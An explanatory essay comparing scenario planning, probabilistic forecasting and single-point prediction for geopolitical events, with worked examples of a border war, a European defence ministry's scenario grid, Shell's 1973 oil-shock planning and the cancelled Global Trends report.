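# Scenario planning and probabilistic reasoning for hard-to-forecast geopolitical events, compared with single-point prediction

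## Why geopolitical events are hard to forecast, and the forms a forecast can take

Geopolitical forecasting is the attempt to predict what states and armed groups will do, for example whether a war will start, a ceasefire will hold, a coup will succeed or a navy will lift a blockade. The oldest method is single-point prediction, in which the forecaster names the one outcome they expect. Two families of methods are alternatives to it. Scenario planners write several contrasting accounts of how the future could unfold, so that decision-makers can prepare for more than one. Probabilistic forecasters assign probabilities to outcomes, such as a 30% chance that two countries go to war by the end of the year, or spread probability over the full range of possible death tolls. Whether either approach improves on a single best guess depends on why these events are hard to forecast and on what the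 forecaster claims in each kind of forecast.

### Sources of difficulty

Someone who forecasts wars between states has only a handful of cases a year to learn from, while a weather forecaster gets a new one every day. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a standard source of data on organised violence, counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946 and up from two in 2023 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). A forecaster who relied on the recent average would have started from too low a rate. Cases are even rarer at a finer geographic scale. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) divide Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares, each half a degree across, and in an average month fewer than 0.4% of them have any recorded deaths from fighting that involves a state. They add that very similar circumstances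 have led to widely different outcomes.

How rare war looks also depends on which cases one counts. Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen, before considering the details of the case. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, calls the most obvious base rate, the share of all country pairs that fight in a given year, almost useless because it is close to zero. Most pairs have nothing to fight about, whereas analysts ask about pairs already in crisis. Of the international crises since 1945 in one long-running dataset, 17% reached full-scale war and roughly a quarter involved no violence. Crises that opened with a violent act escalated to serious clashes or full-scale war 61% of the time, compared with 19% for those that opened with a mobilisation or a show of force. Narrowing the set of cases makes them more relevant to the one being forecast,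 but leaves fewer from which to estimate a rate.

Secrecy also makes wars hard to forecast. War is destructive, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end would do better to agree on that settlement without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued that they fail to do so largely because each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each gains by bluffing. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that governments can take account of anything they both observe when they bargain, so whatever tips a crisis into war must be something they cannot observe. He compared the situation to poker, which would be pointless if everyone knew everyone's cards. Outsiders rarely know more than the governments do, so he thought researchers might learn to tell which states could fight but would probably do little better than chance at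 picking out the crises that become wars.

This claim is deduced from a model, and Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, reported a mistake in the original proof that bears on how well large samples can test such theories. Rao's figures also fit poorly with the strongest version of the claim, since they differ widely with the opening move of a crisis (61% versus 19%), although a crisis that opens with violence has already partly escalated. Still, better reporting will not eliminate the secrecy. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* presents models in which two states begin with no private information, yet each has reason to keep the other guessing about its military capacity, even at the risk of war.

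The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shows how much more insiders can know than the public. In the week before US forces seized him on 3 January 2026, an account on Polymarket, an online market for bets on events, staked just over $30,000 on his leaving power by the end of the month. Fortune (2026) reported that the account collected about $436,760, which implies an average price of about 7 cents per dollar of payout. That price corresponds to a probability of around 7%, but the people planning the raid knew far more. The account was less than a week old, and the bet raised suspicions of insider trading.

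Actors also respond to forecasts. A government that believes a warning of invasion may reinforce its border and deter the attack, which will make the warning look mistaken. Scientific American's *Are predictions of endless war self-fulfilling?* illustrates the problem with Isaac Asimov's fictional mathematician Hari Seldon, whose predictions can fail if influential people learn of them and change course. A forecast of war can also help cause one, if it prompts a mobilisation that the other side takes for preparation to attack. Forecasters therefore need to say whether they assume anyone will act on the forecast.

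Small decisions can have very large effects. In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor set himself on fire, and uprisings spread across the Arab world within weeks. Data on national income and regime type would not have predicted the date. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (2025) offers some statistical support for this view. It reports that models that simply project recent violence forward matched or beat models with many more variables, and it attributes this to feedback, sudden bursts and short-term adaptation within conflicts. Such models are useful once fighting has begun but are little help in predicting its outbreak.

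Finally, observers may disagree about what happened even after the event. UCDP requires at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year for an armed conflict and at least 1,000 for a war. Other institutions count differently. SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* (2026) lists six conflicts between states in 2025, omitting the one between Israel and Syria, while UCDP lists eight.

Such disagreements become sharper when money is at stake. In June 2026 Pakistan's prime minister announced that the United States and Iran had agreed to a "permanent termination of military operations", but the details that followed described a 60-day arrangement with more talks to come. Polymarket had taken bets on a permanent end to hostilities, and both readings had reasonable support, according to The Next Web's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026). Holders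 of a cryptocurrency token voted "yes" for the 15 June deadline, CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* reported, over the objections of bettors who said the formal signing came two days later. The raid on Caracas had raised a similar problem earlier. Polymarket paid those who had bet on Maduro's exit but ruled that the raid was not an "invasion" because, Quartz reported, the contract required an offensive intended to establish control over territory.

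### One border war, five forecasts

Suppose two neighbouring countries, A and B, dispute a stretch of border. On 1 January someone asks whether they will go to war by 31 December. War here means at least 1,000 battle-related deaths between them during the year, according to UCDP's best estimate. Forecasters can answer in at least five ways.

| Form | The forecast as stated on 1 January |
|---|---|
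| Flat prediction | There will be no war. |
| Point forecast | The fighting will cost 3,000 lives. |
| Probability forecast | The chance of war is 30%. |
| Predictive distribution | Fewer than 25 deaths, 45%; 25 to 999, 25%; 1,000 to 9,999, 22%; 10,000 or more, 8%. |
| Set of scenarios | Patrols skirmish and the commanders calm things down; a deadly clash leads to a two-week war that a mediator ends; A seizes a border town and the war outlasts the year. |

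The flat prediction is the boldest form, and a single war can prove it wrong. In practice, forecasters usually say that war is "unlikely" or leave out the deadline, so no event can prove them wrong. Rao complains that pundits can call war "likely" and later deny having meant anything specific. The remedy is to ask what fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting methods, calls a resolvable question, one with observable criteria and a date. All the numerical forms of forecast depend on such a question.

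A point forecast, a single best guess at a quantity with no statement of uncertainty, commits its author to a figure that will almost certainly be wrong. The toll will be zero, or 212, or 14,000. What counts against the forecast is the size of the miss, but the author has not said how large a miss to expect. Nor is it clear what sort of best guess the figure is. Take the distribution in the table, and suppose that tolls within its four bands average roughly zero, 200, 2,500 and 30,000. The average over all possibilities is then

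0.25 × 200 + 0.22 × 2,500 + 0.08 × 30,000 = 50 + 550 + 2,400 = 3,000.

Yet the most likely single toll could well be zero, and the median, which the toll is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, is somewhere in the dozens. Forecasters who agree about everything could publish any of these numbers. Anyone who reads "3,000 deaths" will suppose that the forecaster expects a war, when the forecaster thinks peace or minor clashes more than twice as likely. A single number can also understate the risk of war. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which presents a model for forecasting deaths, notes that in areas without recent fighting, predicting zero does best on the usual measures of error. A model built to minimise error will therefore seldom predict an outbreak, even though warning of one is what its users most want from it.

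If a forecast gives war a 30% chance and no war a 70% chance, neither outcome contradicts it. Evidence against it has to come from the results of many similar forecasts, or from showing that the forecaster overlooked something knowable at the time.

Someone who publishes the predictive distribution makes many such commitments at once, so the forecast can be wrong in more ways. It still includes the 30%, as the sum of 22% and 8%, but it also gives a 55% chance of at least 25 deaths and an 8% chance of more than 10,000. If 40,000 people died, a forecaster who had given 8% to tolls above 10,000 would have done far better than one who had given 0.1%, even if both had given the same probability of war.

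Scenario writers commit themselves to the least. They claim that each scenario is coherent and deserves some preparation, but they need not claim that any of them is probable. Neither peace nor war would refute the set. It would count against the writers if a scenario relied on a step that could not occur, or if events took a course that none of the scenarios resembled, such as a coup in B whose leaders hand over the territory without a shot. In the second case, they could still reply that they never promised a complete list. Being this hard to refute is a weakness if the purpose is to learn what will happen, but it matters less if the purpose is to find out whether a plan would survive a long war.

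### Two meanings of "single-number forecast"

People who object to "single-number forecasts" often use the term for two different things. The number may be a best guess at a quantity, such as 3,000 deaths, or the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as 30%. Mittermaier and colleagues call both "point predictions" and, following earlier work by the political scientist Håvard Hegre and co-authors, argue that they reflect only the most likely outcome and come with no estimate of confidence.

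Both charges are fair against a guess at the death toll, although a published guess may not even be the most likely value. They fail against the probability of war. The most likely outcome in the example is no war, but the forecast covers both outcomes, giving war 30% and no war 70%. With only two outcomes, one probability is the full predictive distribution. (Three outcomes, such as calm, clashes and war, would need two numbers, with the third following by subtraction.) The 30% is also itself a statement of confidence, so asking for another means asking how firmly the evidence supports 30% rather than 20% or 45%. That is a reasonable thing to want to know, but a spread of possible death tolls would not show it.

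A yes-or-no question about war does leave out the war's size. UCDP recorded at least 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025, and a border war with 1,001 deaths would fall in the same category. Anyone who has to plan hospital beds or refugee camps needs more than the probability that a toll crosses a threshold. The remedy is to ask about the quantity, such as the number of deaths. Replacing the 30% with a distribution over war and no war would add no information, because the 30% already determines the probability of both outcomes.

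### What 30% means when the event happens once

Countries A and B will either fight this year or not. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) surveys what a probability could mean for such a one-off event. The most familiar interpretation is long-run frequency, in which the probability of heads is the proportion of heads a coin would approach over endless tosses under identical conditions. But nobody can rerun this year's border dispute. A 30% chance of war could instead mean that war breaks out in 30% of many imagined parallel histories. Dawid considers this closer to science fiction than to science, because no one will ever observe those histories, but he allows that the picture may help people grasp the number.

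A more practical version places the dispute in a group of real cases, but the dispute belongs to several such groups. Rao's figure for serious clashes or worse is 19% for crises that open with a mobilisation and 69% for those in which leaders see the threat as existential, and the dispute between A and B may meet both conditions. In Dawid's more everyday example, a student called Karl is about to sit a statistics examination. His failure rate in other subjects gives one risk, other students' failure rate in statistics gives another, and neither uses everything one might know. Forecasters can use these frequencies, but they still have to judge the probability themselves.

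The main alternative treats probability as a degree of belief: how confident a particular person is, given the information that he or she has. Betting gives this a measurable form. To say 30% is to regard 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if war comes, and to be willing to buy or sell at that price. Two forecasters with different information can then hold different numbers without either having made a mistake. This reading suits cases in which nothing is random at all. Barack Obama said of the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound that it had been "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was there. He was there or he was not, and the 55 described what Obama and his advisers knew. (Some philosophers speak instead of a propensity, a real tendency in the situation itself, but Dawid notes that they offer little guidance on how to find its value.)

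A result of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti connects belief and frequency. Suppose a forecaster sees no reason to distinguish between the cases in a group, so their order makes no difference to her. If she learned the group's long-run frequency, she would have to adopt it as her probability for each case. Once she learns something specific about one of them, she no longer has to. This is a fair description of good practice, which is to start with the base rate and move away from it when there is specific news.

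If she says 30% and the war breaks out, that doesn't prove her wrong, because the outbreak of war would refute only a forecast of 0%. The frequency reading allows for three wars in ten such cases, and on the betting reading 30 cents can be a fair price for a ticket that turns out to pay. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study of national security officials, makes the same point about a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses. He may have misjudged his chances, or he may have been unlucky.

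The war is still weak evidence about whose forecasts to trust. She gave it a 30% chance, six times the 5% one colleague gave and half the 60% another gave, so it should shift some trust from the first colleague to her and from her to the second. Stronger evidence requires more cases. If she gives a 30% chance of war in each of ten unconnected crises and her numbers are right, the chance of six or more wars is just under 5%, and the chance of none is just under 3%. Either result would be a good reason to doubt her calibration, the match between the probabilities she states and how often the events occur. But crises are often connected, and collecting ten comparable ones may take years.

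### Where the methods come from

The methods developed largely separately. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, used scenarios to think about nuclear war. Axios' *A new science of prediction* recounts that the scenarios supplied what Kahn called "ersatz experience" of a kind of war that had no precedent. RAND researchers in the same decade devised the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates over several rounds. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of national estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, tried to assign percentages to words such as "probable". Planners at the oil company Shell took up scenarios around 1970 and made them a tool of business strategy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began to collect and score experts' political forecasts in the 1980s. From 2011 his Good Judgment Project competed in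 forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, and its more than 2,000 volunteers made nearly a million forecasts. Conflict researchers began to forecast full probability distributions over death tolls later still. Mittermaier and colleagues built their models for a competition that asked entrants to predict deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025.

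## How scenarios are built and what they claim

Herman Kahn borrowed the word "scenario" from the film industry, reportedly because it suggested a story more than a forecast. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) collected 77 published definitions, counted the words in them, and found that the definitions largely agree, although papers on the subject often open by complaining about how many conflicting ones there are. Together, the definitions describe a scenario as a story about a plausible future in the world outside an organisation, prepared systematically as part of a set of meaningfully different stories.

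Some of this agreement comes from the choice of sources, since most of the definitions belong to one school of scenario planning, intuitive logics. Some parts of the definition also have more support than others. The word "future" appears in 53 of the 77 definitions, whereas words for the contrast between scenarios make up only 6% of the terms analysed. In 1967, Kahn defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and points of decision, without mentioning the future or a set of scenarios.

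Scenarios are meant to be plausible, which does not mean probable. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) describes plausibility as something a group negotiates by asking whether each step could reasonably lead to the next. A group with narrow experience may therefore dismiss as implausible an event that later happens.

Scenarios differ from forecasts, contingency plans, war games and worst cases. In the border dispute between countries A and B, a forecaster might give war a 30% chance, while a scenario writer would describe how it could come about. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) excludes "projections, predictions, or preferences" from its definition of scenarios. A contingency plan sets out what B's government will do if one particular thing happens, such as evacuating the border towns if A's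 troops cross the river. In a war game, people play the two governments and respond to each other's moves. The organisers usually write a scenario to start from, but nobody writes the ending in advance. A worst case is a single account that planners choose for its severity, such as the fall of B's capital. It may belong in a set of scenarios, but on its own it doesn't show planners what else to prepare for.

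### The intuitive logics procedure

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) calls intuitive logics the standard scenario method. It relies on a group's reasoning about causes, without a computer model, and has no fixed set of steps. Wright and colleagues mention published versions with as few as five steps and as many as fifteen or more. A common version has eight. Suppose the defence ministry of a mid-sized NATO member in central Europe uses it to think about European security in 2036.

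Planners begin with a focal question tied to a decision, such as "Which forces should we order now, if they will arrive in the early 2030s and must still be useful in 2036?" A question this specific helps them decide what matters and how far ahead to look, while "What will happen to Europe?" is too broad to be useful. They also have to settle what lies outside their control. In the basic method, Wright and colleagues explain, the planning organisation is not an actor in its own scenarios. That suits an oil company facing a world market, or a smaller state facing the United States and Russia. It would suit the US government badly, because American policy will be one of the main influences on European security.

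Next the group lists driving forces, usually by working through politics, economics, society, technology, the natural environment and law. It then ranks them by how much they matter to the question and how uncertain their future course is. The table gives illustrative scores out of five.

| Driver | Importance | Uncertainty | Place in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| US willingness to defend Europe | 5 | 5 | First axis |
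| Russia's readiness to use force against NATO members | 5 | 4 | Second axis |
| Unity among European governments | 4 | 4 | Differs from story to story |
| Spread of cheap drones and missiles | 4 | 2 | Same in all four |
| Number of 18-year-olds to recruit | 3 | 1 | Same in all four |
| Ice-free shipping in the Arctic | 2 | 3 | Background detail |

Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at Shell in the 1970s, thought that drivers with little uncertainty deserved as much attention as more uncertain ones. In *Scenarios* (1985), he explained that once heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, anyone can predict a flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares about a week after the rain. He called these predictable developments "predetermined elements". The ministry's supply of recruits is similar, because everyone who will turn 18 in 2036 is already alive. A shortage of young people therefore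 belongs in all four scenarios.

The two drivers that score highest on both counts become axes. Each axis runs between two extremes. Crossing the axes gives four corners, and the group writes a storyline for each.

| | Russia ready to use force | Russia restrained |
|---|---|---|
| **US committed** | *Armed standoff.* Russia rebuilds its army and masses troops near the Baltic states. American brigades stay, and neither side crosses the border. | *Quiet border.* An economic slump forces Moscow to cut its army. Washington keeps its bases, and European governments let defence spending slide. |
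| **US gone** | *Europe alone.* Washington closes its bases in 2029 to concentrate on Asia. European governments close ranks, and Russia tests them by seizing a Baltic border town. | *Loose alliance.* The Americans leave and no attack follows. European governments fall out over who should command and pay for a common defence. |

The axes need to be reasonably independent. If an American departure made Russian aggression nearly certain, nobody could write a convincing *Loose alliance* scenario, and the group would in effect have only one axis.

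The planners then check each story for contradictions. Suppose the first draft of *Europe alone* has European armies replacing American satellites, tanker aircraft and air defences within two years, by 2031. That is too fast. The group can move the replacement to the late 2030s, which leaves a gap of several years and gives Moscow a reason to act during it. The planners also check motives. Wack's team asked what each oil-producing state would want. They expected Iran's reserves to start shrinking after about 1975, when higher prices would serve it better than higher output, and they concluded that in Iran's place they would favour higher prices too.

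The ministry then tests its options against the four futures. Heavy brigades that rely on American air cover do well only in the two where the Americans stay. The country's own air defences and ammunition stocks are useful in every future except *Quiet border*, where they are an expensive precaution. Wright and colleagues note that planners usually record such judgements with ticks and crosses, and that the basic method offers no way to trade one objective off against another. Here air defence gets three ticks and the heavy brigades get two. But counting ticks treats all four futures as equally likely, even though the method assigns no probabilities (planners disagree about whether it should).

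Finally, the group picks signposts, which are signs that events are starting to resemble one story more than the others. Cuts by Congress to the budget for European bases would point towards the bottom row, and new barracks and railway sidings on the Russian side of the Finnish border would point towards the left-hand column. Someone has to watch for these signposts and have the authority to reopen the procurement plan, or the scenarios will have no effect after the workshop.

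### What two axes leave out

Wack had tried a two-by-two grid at Shell's French subsidiary and thought little of the result. One axis was whether the supply of natural gas would be large or small, and the other was whether the French government would keep or liberalise its regulation of the oil market. The four scenarios led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". Managers already knew that both were uncertain, and the grid gave them no better grounds for judging either. Wack did find the grid useful as a first step, because he learned which outcomes were already settled by studying how the uncertainties interacted, but he did not build his later scenarios at Shell from a grid.

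A grid also leaves out most combinations of drivers. If each of the ministry's six drivers can go one of two ways, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the four stories cover four of them. Many of the other 60 would add nothing, but some would give planners a new situation to consider. In the ministry's grid, European governments quarrel only in the corner where the Americans leave and Russia is restrained. Nobody has to plan for a divided Europe under attack, which may be the most dangerous combination, because unity ranked third and the grid uses only the top two drivers.

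The same people would have imagined different futures if they had chosen different axes. If they had crossed European unity with the spread of nuclear weapons, one corner of the grid would have held several new nuclear powers that distrust one another. They had no reason to consider that future when using the first grid. Neither grid leads naturally to the collapse of the Russian state.

Ranking the drivers can narrow the group's view, because a driver becomes an axis only if the group thinks it is uncertain. Anything everyone takes for granted therefore appears in all four scenarios. A NATO ministry using this method in 1985 to plan for 1995 would probably have rated the Soviet Union's survival as important but nearly certain, and so assumed it in all four scenarios.

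Rank within the organisation also affects which ideas get into the scenarios. Wright and colleagues observe that junior participants may keep unpopular ideas to themselves, and that the basic method does nothing to prevent this. Leaders can also reject unwelcome ideas after they are written down. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team picked from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre worked as a partner of commercial space companies. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected all three scenarios, including the partnership one, which most needed discussion, and wrote their own, which preserved the centre's traditional role. The exercise was still useful, because the arguments at that retreat helped the partnership idea gain ground later.

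Wright and colleagues recommend that each sub-group critique another's scenarios, and that planners bring in outsiders with unconventional views. Planners can also draw several grids before choosing one. These precautions are sensible and should lead a group to consider more drivers. But four scenarios are still a small selection, and the people who choose them tend to pick what they already worry about.

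### Other schools

Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* sorts the main schools of scenario planning by the kind of future they look for. Intuitive logics looks for plausible futures, while La Prospective, the French school that Gaston Berger founded and Michel Godet expanded, looks for preferred ones. Its practitioners may start from a Europe that can defend itself in 2036 and work back to the treaties and arms factories it would need by 2030. This helps people who can shape the outcome, but a government that plans only for the future it wants will be unprepared for others.

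A third school, probabilistic modified trends, seeks probable futures and combines two techniques. In trend-impact analysis, experts project a trend such as defence spending, then adjust it for events that could bend it, each with its own probability and effect. In cross-impact analysis, they estimate how the occurrence of one event would change the probability of another. Suppose they give the United States a 20% chance of leaving NATO by 2036. They put the chance of a Russian attack on a member at 5% overall, but at 15% if the Americans leave. The chance of an attack if the Americans stay must then be 2.5%, because

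0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 3% + 2% = 5%.

The probabilities of the four combinations are 3% for an American departure and an attack, 17% for a departure without an attack, 2% for an attack without a departure, and 78% for neither. A reader of four equally vivid stories would not guess that one of them had more than three-quarters of the probability. But these figures are only as good as the experts' estimates, and the number of pairs to judge grows quickly, from one for two events to 45 for ten.

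### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

The best-known argument for scenarios is Shell's account of how they helped it in the 1973 oil crisis. Shell (2013) says its planners had dared managers to imagine such a crisis, so when Arab producers imposed an embargo that October, its decision-makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". The documents support part of this account.

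In the 1960s, Shell's planning system projected six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Experimental studies looking ahead to the year 2000 suggested that growth in oil could not continue. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell then brought in Wack from its French subsidiary to win the attention of its most senior executives. His team's first four scenarios, in 1971, ranged from business as usual to a tripling of the tax collected by producing governments. By Wack's own account, the scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but managers could not use them.

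In September 1972 the team returned with six scenarios in two families. In the first family, oil supplies ran short around 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. Its three scenarios differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody solved the problem. The second family described ways the world might escape a shortage, and Wack used it to show managers how much they were taking for granted. One of its scenarios needed three "miracles" at once. Explorers had to make very large finds in every oil region, producers had to pump out their reserves for money they could not usefully spend, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough. Even with only three regions and independent results, the chance that all would yield enough would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. Wack thought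 the second family was what won over top management, which suggests that probabilities helped make the case for a method known for avoiding them.

Top managers extended scenario planning to the central offices and larger subsidiaries, and agreed to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. Wack estimated that, lower in the company, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard. He wrote that in new scenarios in 1973, planners treated the disruption as certain and told managers to prepare for "the rapids", and that the embargo convinced anyone who still doubted. He also reports that Shell gave its national companies more freedom to make decisions, which helped them adjust faster afterwards.

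Wack published this account twelve years after the event. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, checks it against the scenario books and his own memory; he was Shell's chief economist from January 1974. Shell's planners did expect, in the January 1973 book, sudden changes in the price and availability of oil before 1980, but the price in their most expensive scenario, "Energy Crisis", rose only to $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson recalls that before he joined the company he had given its chairman a best guess of $10 to $12, and that the actual rise was in line with what they both expected. If he remembers correctly, an outsider's point forecast was closer to the actual price than the highest price in the scenarios.

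Jefferson also dates "the Rapids" to a book of October 1974, a year after the embargo, while Wack places the idea before the embargo. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) illustrates Wack's September 1972 talk with a river diagram from the same 1974 book. The planners may have used the image in talks before they printed it, but the printed diagram is weak evidence of what managers heard before the crisis.

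It is harder to establish whether the scenarios changed what Shell did. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traced the technique from nuclear-war planning to the boardroom. Turnbull reports that Fosbrook doubts it much affected Shell's operations and regards the story as more a product of business schools than of business history. Turnbull accepts that Wack and his admirers built his reputation afterwards, but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the work influenced the company, and in British archives that it reached Edward Heath's government. Jefferson reports that early scenarios projecting growth in nuclear power led Shell to buy half of a reactor business in 1973, a costly investment it gave up in 1981.

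Other oil companies also foresaw supply problems, so it is hard to credit Shell's foresight to scenarios in particular. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, notes that a 1967 BP study foresaw that OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, would constrain supply, and Turnbull writes that other companies also warned governments of shortages. Andersson sees Shell's scenarios partly as tools of influence that contrasted a prosperous world of open markets with a declining one under government control. On this reading, Shell's choice of scenarios served its interests as well as its desire to understand the future.

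On a fair reading, Shell's planners correctly identified a political threat to supply, but expected it about two years too late and underestimated the price. The evidence that they succeeded in preparing the company comes mostly from people who took part. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, found little empirical research on Wack's contribution, even though Wack's articles are among the most cited in the field.

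Persuading managers to act remained difficult. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, judge that Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less farsighted than the early ones but had far more impact, because senior leaders took ownership of them. At other companies, scenario planning can become a formality. A study of 24 large Australian companies, which Chermack and colleagues summarise, found that most said little about how they had built their climate scenarios, and only some could point to a resulting change in investment, business model or risk management.

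### Global Trends 2040 and the cancelled edition

From the late 1990s, the US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, released a public report called *Global Trends* about every four years. The council is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which describes the series as a framework for each new administration and says it does not offer a "specific prediction of the world".

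*Global Trends 2040* (2021) starts from four structural forces: demographics and human development, the environment, economics, and technology. It treats these as the more foreseeable part of the future, then examines how societies, states and the international system might respond. It builds its scenarios around three questions rather than two axes: how severe global challenges will become, how states and other actors will engage with the world, and what governments will put first.

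The answers produced five scenarios. In "Renaissance of Democracies", the United States and its allies lead a revival based on open societies and new technology. In "A World Adrift", international rules break down, Western countries are divided, and China gains ground without taking charge. In "Competitive Coexistence", the United States and China trade heavily while competing for leadership. In "Separate Silos", globalisation has collapsed into self-protecting economic and security blocs. In "Tragedy and Mobilization", a global food catastrophe prompts a worldwide movement for change, led by the European Union and China.

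The first three scenarios centre on relations between Washington and Beijing. None of the five centres on a major land war in Europe, although Russia invaded Ukraine within a year of publication. The scenarios describe the world in 2040, so the invasion does not refute them, but it does show how little a European defence ministry could learn from them about the decade it was planning for.

No edition followed in 2025. That August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, closed the Strategic Futures Group, the team that wrote the reports, as part of a plan to cut her office by nearly half. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accused the group of neglecting its purpose and serving a "partisan political agenda". It added that Gabbard's staff had reviewed a draft of the 2025 report and found that the draft broke professional standards of analysis and ran counter to all of the president's national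 security priorities.

Critics gave a different explanation. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials said the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever pursued a political agenda and said the country might now be less prepared for such threats.

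The fact sheet does not quote the draft or name a standard that it broke, so outsiders cannot judge that charge from the fact sheet alone. The complaint about the president's priorities does not show whether the draft was sound, because scenarios exist to describe conditions that a government does not control and may not welcome. Straight Arrow News adds that a later administration would find the series hard to revive, because each edition took months of work under the outgoing administration and came out soon after the new one took office.

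## Whether scenarios should be given probabilities

Scenario planners have disagreed about whether to assign probabilities since companies adopted the method. Kahn considered his scenarios hypothetical and saw no use for probabilities. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric wrote four scenarios of the American consumer market in 1971 and gave them rough probabilities. Wack's team at Shell gave none, and Wilson came to agree with Wack after joining the consultancy SRI International. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, tells this history and sides with the minority who kept using probabilities. He had worked on more than a hundred scenario projects, mostly with a method that assigned probabilities, so he knew the practice well but had an interest in defending it.

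Opponents of giving scenarios probabilities argue that nobody can list every possible future, that a detailed scenario almost never happens exactly as described, that numbers distract managers, and that there are no data to derive the numbers from. A planner can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

### Incomplete lists and over-detailed stories

Probabilities must add up to 100% across outcomes that don't overlap and that cover every possibility. Suppose the defence ministry in the earlier example gives *Quiet border* 40%, *Loose alliance* 30%, *Armed standoff* 20% and *Europe alone* 10%. That leaves nothing for the collapse of the Russian state, which none of the four stories describes. If the ministry later gives collapse 10%, the other four figures have to shrink, although nobody has learned anything new about those futures. The economist George Shackle thought this made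 probability unsuitable for important decisions. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, agrees, because rivals keep inventing new moves, so the list of possible outcomes is never complete.

The usual reply is to add a category for everything else. The ministry could reserve 10% for "something else" and scale its four figures down to 36%, 27%, 18% and 9%. If it later gives a Russian collapse 4%, it can take the 4 points from the reserve and leave the other figures alone. Shackle objected that such a category only admits that the list is incomplete. It does, but its size also shows how incomplete the ministry believes the list to be. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) makes the better objection that the category does nothing to stop its contents from surprising people.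 Nor can a ministry buy equipment for an event it hasn't identified. But these are reasons to keep looking for new possible futures, which planners can do whether or not they use numbers.

The ministry could also make its list complete by definition. At the end of 2036, American brigades will either be in Europe or not, and Russia will either have attacked a NATO member or not, so every future falls into one of four combinations. Such a list is easy to make, but it is much harder to make a complete list with classes narrow enough to plan for. The combination of American brigades and no attack, for example, would include both a quiet border and a Russia that has broken up and lost track of its nuclear weapons.

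Detail causes a different problem. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), a review of scenario methods in climate, energy and law, gives the example of energy scenarios that each specify a path for the price of electricity. The real price will almost certainly follow none of them exactly, so a probability for any one path is arguably meaningless. *Europe alone* is just as specific. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the Americans leave and Russia is ready to use force. In the story, Washington closes its bases in 2029, European governments close ranks, and Russia seizes a Baltic border town. If those details have chances of 20%, 60% and 10%, each assuming the ones before it, the chance of the whole story is

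0.10 × 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.0012,

or about one in 800.

Defenders of probabilities reply that the 10% applies to the whole class of futures in which the Americans have gone and Russia is aggressive, whatever the dates and places, and that the story is one example from that class. This answers the objection as long as planners define the limits of each class. But planners test their plans against the example, and air defences that would save the border town might be useless against a blockade of the Baltic ports, which belongs to the same class. Readers may also attach the 10% to the story itself, since added detail can make an account seem more likely even though it can only lower the probability (the conjunction fallacy).

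### What managers do with the numbers

Shell's planners deliberately left probabilities out of their scenarios. Derbyshire reports Jefferson's explanation that the numbers attracted too much attention and people lost the will to examine futures that seemed improbable, including some that could have done great damage. One of Wack's colleagues remembered him calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". According to Millett, planners at Shell, SRI International and the consultancy Global Business Network also thought that a figure suggests more precision than anyone has. They found that teams could usually agree that a story was plausible but rarely on how probable it was, and they feared that arguing about it would divide the team. They wanted managers to consider all the scenarios equally likely and to prepare for each.

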